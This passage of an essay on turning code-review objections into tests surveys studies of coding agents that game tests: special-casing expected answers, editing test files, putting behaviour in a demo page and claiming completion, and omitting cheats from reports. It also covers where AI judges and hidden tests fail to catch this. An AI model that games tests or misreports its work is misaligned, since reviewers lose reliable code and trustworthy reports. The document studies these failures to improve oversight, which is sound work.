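| Visible pass rate in those runs (%) | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden pass rate (%) | 97.3 | 77.7 |
| Mutation score (%) | 95.9 | 100 |

On the revised specifications, the visible tests caught every planted fault, yet prompts that passed every visible test failed more than a fifth of the hidden tests. In the worst run, the prompt passed only 51.1% of them. A perfect mutation score is therefore weak assurance, at least when each specification has five to seven planted faults.

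These results don't show that TDAD prevents gaming. The second model may have fitted the prompt to the visible tests, or it may have written a prompt in good faith that failed on reworded messages. Rehan did not compare the system with a version without hidden tests or one without mutants, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role.

### Why hidden tests added little in EvilGenie

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared hidden tests with a model that reads the code. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could edit both the tests and the script that ran them. They withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The main comparison used Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all with 2025 models.

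Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven of them were clear cheats. Three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as code that handles small inputs correctly and always answers 0 for large ones. The other four were honest attempts; three were too slow and one missed a special case. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of cheating.

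Hidden tests also missed some bad code. Three more of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues picked the hidden tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so both sets had the same gaps. If nearly all the large inputs in a collection have the answer 0, code that always answers 0 will probably pass both sets.

GPT-5, which was given the problem and the submitted program but not the tests, did better. On problems whose tests were sound, it missed no known cheat and raised one false alarm, so hidden tests could add very little. But only 12 of the 308 submissions used to compare judges were confirmed cheats, and people mostly checked submissions that some method had already flagged, so other cheats may have gone unnoticed.

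Hidden tests are still useful, because on problems with sound tests, no hard-coded solution passed every hidden test. They are also cheaper than a model, and a misleading comment in the code can't change their result. But a team should write them to cover what the visible tests leave out. If the agent can see the keyboard test for `[1]`, a hidden test for `[2]` would catch code that special-cases `[1]` but accept a fix that checks only the first row. A hidden test for `[["yes", "no"], 1]` would catch both. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues filled gaps in the visible tests the same way, with hidden tests that combined features.

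### What the agent loses when tests are hidden

Teams turn objections into tests partly to give the agent a definite goal, and hiding the tests removes that benefit. In *ExecCritic*, feedback from good tests helped agents repair their patches. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), leaving tests for earlier requests in the project while agents worked on later ones raised pass rates by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The old tests showed the agents when they had broken something that used to work, and also revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on.

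A team can also let the agent see the test results but not the test code. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports an experiment at Microsoft in which two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent were asked to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for a different web framework. In six runs without access to the 222 tests, the finished libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In another 12 runs, the agents could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. In one of these runs, the agent never used the tests, and its library passed 161. The libraries from the other 11 runs passed 221 or 222.

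But in seven of those 11 runs, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page and left the matching part of the library unused or missing. One agent wrote a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, then reported that it had finished. The tests operated the demonstration page, so they couldn't detect where the behaviour came from. These agents hadn't copied any answers, and hiding the test code didn't prevent the problem. A reviewer who opened the project would have noticed that the library was missing.

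For most objections, the best approach is probably to show the agent the test made from the reviewer's own example and hide a few variations on it until the agent has finished. The agent then has a clear target and less to gain from special-casing that example. The hidden variations must follow from what the reviewer wrote, because the agent can't discover an unstated requirement in a test it can't see. Hidden tests also become less useful once they fail, because the team has to tell the agent something about the failure and the agent can then fit its code to that. Rehan's plan for real use is to make failing hidden tests visible and rebuild the prompt, which means the team needs a supply of new hidden tests.

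### Having a model read the code

A person reading the keyboard function would notice the branch for `[1]` at once, and a language model can check every change the same way. Ghosh's study, *Truthgate*, tested this on impossible contest problems from ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, far more than Opus 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, and all three models passed only by special-casing. They passed only tasks with one wrong expected answer and none whose tests contradicted each other, since a single special case can't satisfy contradictory tests.

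The agents cheated 55 times, counting runs in which they had received a warning. A judge running Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55. Fixed rules, which checked for signs such as edited test files or test inputs copied into the solution, caught 27. The rules missed special cases that didn't repeat the test's input, such as a line returning 0 whenever a certain value is 0. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. In three of these, the agent had adapted its code to fit a test that was thought to be sound but was wrong.

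Judges do worse on larger programs and subtler cheats. The judges Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where a change can involve several files. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian had a model write 517 realistic coding sessions, about half of which contained a cheat meant to be hard to spot. On a score that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. A team that asks an agent for several versions of a patch could therefore show the judge all of them together.

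A judge also has to distinguish cheating from honest failure, which is usually much more common. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this with an agent that matched orders to delivery records and could inflate its own completion score. With one prompt, a small Llama model caught 4 of 14 cheats and flagged none of 35 honest failures. With another, it caught 13 cheats but flagged 20 honest failures. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 cheats and flagged one honest failure.

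In 30 scripted examples, the agent added easy, irrelevant orders to its list to raise its completion rate. Gemini's prompt didn't name this kind of cheat, and although Gemini usually described it accurately, it never called it manipulation. Fixed rules caught all 14 of the ordinary cheats, but Kezendirane had used the same definitions to label them, so the high score is unsurprising. Rules are cheap to run and consistent for known tricks such as edited tests, but no set of rules can list every way an agent might write a special case.

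A judge in code review should probably see the reviewer's objection and the tests as well as the code. Both of the cheats that GPT-5 missed in EvilGenie involved a coding problem with an incorrect test. Without seeing that test, GPT-5 could easily mistake code written to satisfy it for an ordinary error.

### Warning the agent and asking what it did

Ghosh also tried adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions, using the same 60 tasks each time.

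| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the session and check for cheating (paraphrased) | 8 |
| "A person will review your work and the test results afterwards." | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

Sonnet did about as well on ordinary versions of the tasks with each sentence, passing 28 or 29 of 30, as it did without one, when it passed 29. The sentence that worked best doesn't mention an observer, so fear of getting caught may not explain the effect. A warning has to be in place from the start, because 16 of the 55 cheats were in the first version of the code, which the agent wrote before running any tests.

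Other models respond differently. When Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file, Kimi K3's cheating fell from 57 of 60 runs to 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 97% of runs to 75%. The notice made no clear difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus or Gemini 3.6 Flash. Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in that study, with or without the notice, perhaps because the tasks were simple enough to make the mistake in the test obvious. A direct prohibition can also fail. Most of the agents Vaid studied special-cased after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, despite instructions not to.

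Asking an agent what it did can reveal a cheat. After each task, Ghosh asked the agent to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The agent disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. In one, Sonnet wrote that a result was "hardcoded to False even though my own brute force says it should be True." Without that question, Sonnet mentioned its special case in none of 47 cheats, Opus in none of 5, and Haiku in 2 of 3. The judge could catch every cheat from these reports alone, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do with an agent that stayed silent.

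Ozer and Nti's study required agents to submit a report, but only 142 of the 467 reports on cheating runs clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of 83 reports, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. It takes little effort to ask for a report every time, but a report that mentions no special case isn't evidence that the code has none.

### Letting the agent report a bad test

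When a test is wrong, an agent with no permitted way to report it can only fail or cheat. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human. On tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Ozer and Nti got an even larger effect by telling agents that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs, including 200 by the five models that had cheated before. The researchers still told the agents that the task is accepted when all tests pass, so a team could add the same guidance to a test contract without giving up that rule.

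In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave agents a dedicated tool for reporting faulty tests. Eight models worked on nine EvilGenie problems whose tests had known faults. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs with no protection, 15.0% with the reporting tool, 9.7% with a written policy against gaming, and 5.3% with both. The share of problems they solved did not change significantly. They filed 154 reports, of which 153 correctly identified the fault, so a team could use the reports to find which tests to repair.

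With both protections in place, six models stopped cheating entirely, and the 19 remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. In 15 of those cases, the agent had edited the test files. Making the files read-only and doing a clean re-run would have dealt with these. The tool's effect is partly due to wording, though, because the instructions that came with it also told agents that reporting a problem is always better than gaming the tests.

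Every problem in the runs with the reporting tool had a faulty test, so Gomez's results can't show how often agents would report a sound test as faulty. In code review, an agent might call a test wrong because the code is hard to fix. A report should therefore pause the work but leave the test in place, and the reviewer who made the objection should decide whether the test or the agent is right.

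## What happens to objections that no test can express?

Only 18% of the comments in c-CRAB became tests. Many of the rest were thanks or questions, but some were real objections. A test contract doesn't force a team to drop these, because the team can still send them to the agent in prose. Critics worry that people and agents will neglect them because the tests decide whether the code is accepted. Economists have studied a similar problem in workplaces and identified a condition under which this neglect should happen.

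### When rewarding one task harms another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills in the exam. In the model, either side can be right, depending on how doing more of one kind of teaching changes the effort the other requires.

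Suppose a worker puts effort $t_1$ into a task the employer can measure and $t_2$ into one the employer can't. The worker bears a private cost $C(t_1, t_2)$, which covers tiredness, boredom and whatever else the effort uses up. The employer pays a reward $\alpha$ for each unit of $t_1$ and nothing extra for $t_2$. The worker still does some of the second task, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Their equations imply that a higher reward changes this unrewarded effort by

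$$\frac{\partial t_2}{\partial \alpha} = -\frac{C_{12}}{C_{11}C_{22} - C_{12}^2}.$$

The subscripts stand for second derivatives, and the denominator is positive, so the sign of $C_{12}$ determines the direction of the effect. $C_{12}$ measures how much more costly the second task becomes when the worker does more of the first. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the other. If it is negative, they are complements, and the same reward increases effort on both.

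Here is an invented example with a programmer who divides time between making code behave correctly, which tests measure, and making it readable, which they don't. Let the cost be

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + c\,t_1t_2 - b(t_1 + t_2),$$

where $c$ is the interaction $C_{12}$ and $b$ is the programmer's liking for the work. In each row of the table, $b$ has the value that makes the programmer spend four hours on each task without a reward. The employer then offers 3 for every hour spent on behaviour. To the project, an hour on behaviour is worth 1 and an hour on readability is worth 3.

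| The two tasks are | $c$ | $b$ | Hours on behaviour, with reward | Hours on readability, with reward | Value without reward | Value with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 16 | 19 |
| Complements | −0.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 16 | 26 |

When the tasks are substitutes, the programmer works ten hours instead of eight and the project gains less. Better tests would not solve this. With perfect measurement, the best reward in the model is $B_1 - B_2C_{12}/C_{22}$, where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an hour on each task. For substitutes this is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the employer shouldn't reward the measured task at all. For complements it is 2.5. A test contract could therefore do harm even if every test faithfully expressed an objection, which is the most precise version of the narrowing argument.

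### Do agents and reviewers behave like this?

A coding agent earns no wage and doesn't get tired, so "cost" has to mean a limited resource, such as the tokens it can use or the attempts it gets before the team stops it. An agent that uses more of these to get a test to pass has fewer left for tidying the code. But well-organised code is easier to repair, so care over structure may also help an agent pass its tests. Passing tests and tidying code could therefore be substitutes on one change and complements on another.

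Ma and colleagues' experiment looks like a case of substitution, because most of the agents that worked towards the tests neglected part of the library they had been asked to build. However, other agents with the same tests did build that part. Like Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers, agents will often do unrewarded work because somebody asked for it, so a line about readability in their instructions could partly offset the influence of the tests.

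The model fits a busy reviewer better, because an hour spent on one task can't be spent on another. However, it supports two opposite predictions. If a team judges reviewers by how fast they clear changes with passing tests, it rewards the measured task, and the first row of the table applies. But a test contract also removes work, because a machine reruns the tests and the reviewer no longer has to recheck the behaviour by hand. If a reviewer with the costs in the first row spent no hours on behaviour, they would spend six hours on readability, up from four.

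Reviewers can examine design more closely if they keep the time that executable tests save them. If their team instead uses that time to put more changes through, objections that no test can express will be crowded out, as critics expect. Teams whose agents produce code faster than anyone can read it are under pressure to do this.

One of the two remedies Holmstrom and Milgrom offer is to weaken the reward. They note that home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although lateness is easy to measure and homeowners hate it. In their model, a fixed price is best if the job is worthless without attention to detail, which nobody can measure, because any bonus for speed would make the builder focus only on speed. The equivalent in code review would be to show the agent its test results but let a person decide whether to accept the code.

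Their other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Strong incentives for the first worker then don't draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. A team can do this by having the implementing agent work towards the tests while a separate reviewer, human or AI, judges everything else.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A METR study published in March 2026 shows how much reviewers can still object to in code that passes its tests. Four active maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches to those projects. Five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, had written the patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch or ask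 for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

Maintainers are sometimes stricter than their own project was when it merged a patch, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

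METR's published figures imply that the maintainers would have merged a little under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjustment raises that to about 55%, and METR summarizes the result as roughly half not being merged. Averaged over the five models, the score from the tests was 24 percentage points higher than the score from the maintainers' adjusted decisions. The result was much the same when a patch counted as good enough if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

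The adjustment may be imperfect. METR points out that the maintainers could have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more generous towards those patches, the true baseline is below 68% and the gap is smaller. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests in the agents' patches, which real reviewers would probably not do.

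The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some fell short on quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the complaints about quality are clearly objections that tests struggle to express. Better tests could have caught many of the bugs and breakages, so the rejected half includes patches that passed because the tests were weak, as well as patches with problems no test could cover.

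From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, acceptance by maintainers hardly improved, but many more patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. An evaluation based on tests would have shown clear progress that the maintainers didn't see. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

If agents were getting better at passing tests at the expense of everything else, we would expect acceptance to stall or fall as test scores rose. METR finds that acceptance grew about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When only the leading models are counted, the difference shrinks to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. This is weak evidence that acceptance is growing more slowly than test scores, and no evidence that agents are getting worse at the parts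 of the work nobody tests.

METR also stresses that the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. It doesn't claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. A test contract would supply some of the missing feedback. If a maintainer rejected a patch because it had a bug, somebody could write a test for the bug and the agent could try again. If the complaint was that the code was verbose, the agent would need the comment itself. METR's results are therefore a reason to return objections to the agent, but they don't show how many of the rejected patches could have been fixed with tests alone. All five models are also well behind current ones.

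### Where reviewers look when tests pass

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents every day. The researchers found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One said that reading test results was easier than going through the code. Another thought that with good enough tests, "we don't even need to take a look at the source folder anymore."

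The developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. Each time they asked for a fix, they felt they had to reread everything, since the agent might have changed something else. Running a test after each revision removes some of that rereading.

Not everyone relied on tests this much. One developer working on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others were strict with old, complicated code but let agents run freely on prototypes. The researchers didn't check whether those who relied on tests accepted worse code. Interviews with 17 people can't show how common the habit is, although a minority in the LeadDev survey also mostly check that code runs and passes. The habit is risky in any case, because a pass is often weak evidence that a whole change is sound.

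Several developers added that relying on tests works only if the tests are good. The one who wanted to ignore the source folder said that people would have to review the tests and take full responsibility for them. On this view, reviewers would need to read the tests carefully instead of the code.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,892 pull requests from six large projects: Pandas, Moby, Spark, Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow. In pull requests that changed both ordinary code and tests, reviewers commented on only 27% of the test files, compared with 36% of the ordinary files.

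The researchers then compared the year before and the year after each project adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run a project's tests automatically on every pull request. They measured the ratio of the odds that an ordinary file receives a comment to the odds that a test file does. Across all six projects, the change in this ratio at adoption could easily be due to chance (p = 0.537). After they excluded VSCode, where less than 1% of review comments concerned test files, the ratio rose by about 39% (p = 0.007).

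Excluding a project after seeing the results makes a finding less reliable, and the change did not develop into a longer trend. Of the individual projects, only Pandas and Spark showed a clear fall in the discussion of tests. Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow had almost no such discussion in a typical month to begin with. A reviewer may also read a test, find nothing wrong and leave no comment.

The shift towards ordinary code is measured as a ratio, which also rises when reviewers say less about tests, as happened in Pandas and Spark. The shift may therefore not mean that automation freed reviewers' attention, as its supporters hope, and the study doesn't establish whether anyone used the time to raise objections about design or readability. The more direct concern for test contracts is that people may stop questioning tests once a machine runs them. A contract made from misread objections would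 then go unchallenged.

### Criteria that a judge can check

Some teams write down the requirements that tests can't capture and have an AI model judge whether the code meets them. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness (the software that surrounds a model and passes work between agents) built on this idea. A planner turns a request of a few sentences into a specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator judges it.

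Before writing any code for a stage of work, the generator and the evaluator agree on what the company calls a sprint contract. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator raises objections until the two agree. In a run that built a tool for making retro video games, the contract for one stage had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator then opened the running program in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It also graded the program on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any of these scores fell below the threshold, the stage failed and the generator received a written account of what was wrong.

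This contract covers more than a set of tests could, because the evaluator can try things nobody scripted and can grade qualities like visual design. The engineer who built the harness asked the evaluator to judge whether a page follows stated principles rather than whether it is beautiful. The principles called for a coherent mood, signs of deliberate choices, and none of the stock patterns that make a page look machine-made. Scored examples showed the evaluator how the engineer would apply them.

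At first, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it did find real problems, it explained them away as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, noted judgements they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in less prominent features.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced a game maker with a playable game when it used the harness, but without the harness the game didn't respond to the player. The run with the harness cost more than 20 times as much, and a single pair of runs, judged by the person who built the system, can't show how much of the improvement came from the contract. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the separate stages and their contracts but kept the evaluator for a final check. That check still found missing features in a music program, including a record button that didn't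 record. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was less useful for judging the music.

Written criteria can narrow the work too. The generator saw the same criteria as the evaluator, and a phrase describing the best designs as "museum quality" pushed its pages towards one particular look. The engineer sometimes preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, even though scores generally rose. An agent can fit its work to a rubric (a list of criteria with rules for scoring each one), much as it can fit code to a test.

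A rubric can nevertheless express objections that defeat a test. Suppose a reviewer complains that a change adds a second date parser that gives the same answers as the project's existing one, `parse_date`. An invented rubric entry might read:

- **Required:** the new code reads dates with the project's existing parser.
- **Also acceptable:** the change extends `parse_date`, or replaces it everywhere.
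- **Partly met:** some of the new code still uses the second parser.

Like the PostHog test, a search for the name `parse_date` would accept some bad changes and reject some good ones.

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how reliably a model can apply such criteria. Its benchmark has 43 tasks from mature company software, each with a document describing what the business wants. The accepted human-supervised changes had a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files. The researchers derived 750 criteria from the documents and these changes, and people who knew the business checked every one. Each criterion specifies the required behaviour and any allowed alternatives, and cannot be changed once the agents start.

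The judging has three steps. A program first rejects anything that plainly breaks an explicit requirement. It then follows the connections between functions to collect the code that bears on each criterion. Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 decides whether that code meets the criterion's conditions, citing evidence for each decision, and fixed rules turn the decisions into a verdict of covered, partial or missing. The score for a task is

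$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, $y_i$ is the verdict on it, and $\phi$ is 1 for covered, 0.5 for partial and 0 for missing.

The researchers compared seven ways of judging the same patches with the consensus of three technical staff.

| Method | Agreement with consensus (%) |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 95.2 |
| Whole patch instead of selected evidence | 87.7 |
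| Agent that searches the project freely, with detailed criteria | 78.0 |
| Simple AI judge | 77.6 |
| Full procedure, but judge gives one overall verdict per criterion | 76.3 |
| Simple AI judge with detailed criteria | 76.0 |
| Full procedure without detailed criteria | 70.3 |

A detailed rubric did not improve the simple judge, but removing it from the full procedure hurt performance more than any other change. A team that only pastes careful criteria into a prompt may therefore gain little, because the judge also needs the right evidence and has to work through the conditions one at a time.

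The full procedure's 95.2% is probably too high. The three staff members reached their consensus by reviewing the procedure's verdicts and the evidence it cited, then deciding whether the verdicts were justified. People who see a proposed answer tend to lean towards it, and the simpler judges did not have this advantage.

Two other checks don't depend on the consensus. When the researchers submitted patches with the expected names but empty bodies, the average score was 4 out of 100. Many structural tests would have passed that code. They also had one model's patches judged three times, with average scores of 66.7, 66.5 and 66.4. The standard deviation of a single task's score was 2.4 points when the same patch was judged again, compared with 8.8 when the agent redid the work. But the number of tasks that counted as fully delivered was three, two and three, so a strict gate would sometimes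 give different results for identical code that scored near the pass mark.

These criteria mostly concern what a program must do and how its parts connect. The researchers scored naming, architecture and coding conventions separately, left those scores out of the result, and did not compare them with expert opinion. Their evidence therefore supports using rubrics for large requirements that take a lot of work to test, but doesn't show how well a model would judge whether code is too complicated. It is even harder to handle the objection of Allspaw's experienced engineer, who reads a change and says "I don't understand this". A model can grade clarity, but the people who maintain the code may still find it unclear even if the model doesn't.

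Liu and colleagues also found that agents did worse when requirements were left unsaid. The agents never saw the scoring criteria. Across eight models, the average score was 75.0 on tasks where less than a quarter of the criteria went beyond the document's explicit wording, and 56.8 on tasks where more than half did. Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully delivered only 14% of the tasks. So it is worth writing an objection down for the agent even if nobody can turn it into a test.

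### Keeping people for some of the changes

The Claude Code team has gone further than most in deciding where people are still needed. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. The team aims for most pull requests to be merged with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Wang describes review as a way to find faults before release and to spread understanding of the code through the team.

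Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the changes afresh. Once it is open, automatic checks run, several agents look for bugs, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. A classifier then estimates the risk and requires zero, one or two human approvers. After the merge, the team tries most changes internally and releases them gradually so it can undo mistakes quickly.

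*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that some files always need a person's approval, including the billing code, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the files that control the automatic checks. An agent's approval does not count. The AI reviewer also stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This rule followed a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review in one night. A change that keeps failing review may have the wrong design, which another list of bugs won't reveal.

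Anthropic offers other teams a similar arrangement. *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of a project and where Claude may approve instead. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises people to concentrate on whether a change does what the plan intended and whether its risk is acceptable, which tests rarely show.

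These arrangements resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's second remedy, with machines doing the checks that are easy to specify and people doing some of the rest. But the team sorts changes by risk, and objections that tests can't express can apply to low-risk changes too. A confusing function in a harmless settings page poses little risk, so it may get no human reader. One such function hardly matters, but a few hundred would make the whole program harder to change.

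Paddo raises a different objection, that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, so they can all miss the same thing. Paddo's own routine adds a review by another company's model. Of 51 such reviews of changes Claude had already reviewed, 29 found a serious bug. Paddo calls the figures rough because one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29, and some of the bugs may have been introduced between the two reviews. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong. A test could express most of the bugs Paddo lists, such as a refund counted twice, once somebody had noticed them. A second model could therefore supply more objections for a test contract, but the examples don't show that it would help with readability or design.

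The Claude Code team reports that between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. Many things changed in those months, including the models, so the figures can't show what the review process contributed. They also provide little evidence about the second job of review, which is to maintain a shared understanding of the code. The team monitors reverts and incidents to check that saving reviewers' time does no harm, but both reflect faults that somebody noticed after the merge, so a loss of shared understanding wouldn't show up in either until it caused a mistake.

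InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. This was probably true of large programs before agents, since each engineer knew some parts well and relied on colleagues for the others. The situation is different if no person has read some parts at all. The next person to object to a change in those parts would first have to work out what the code is for.
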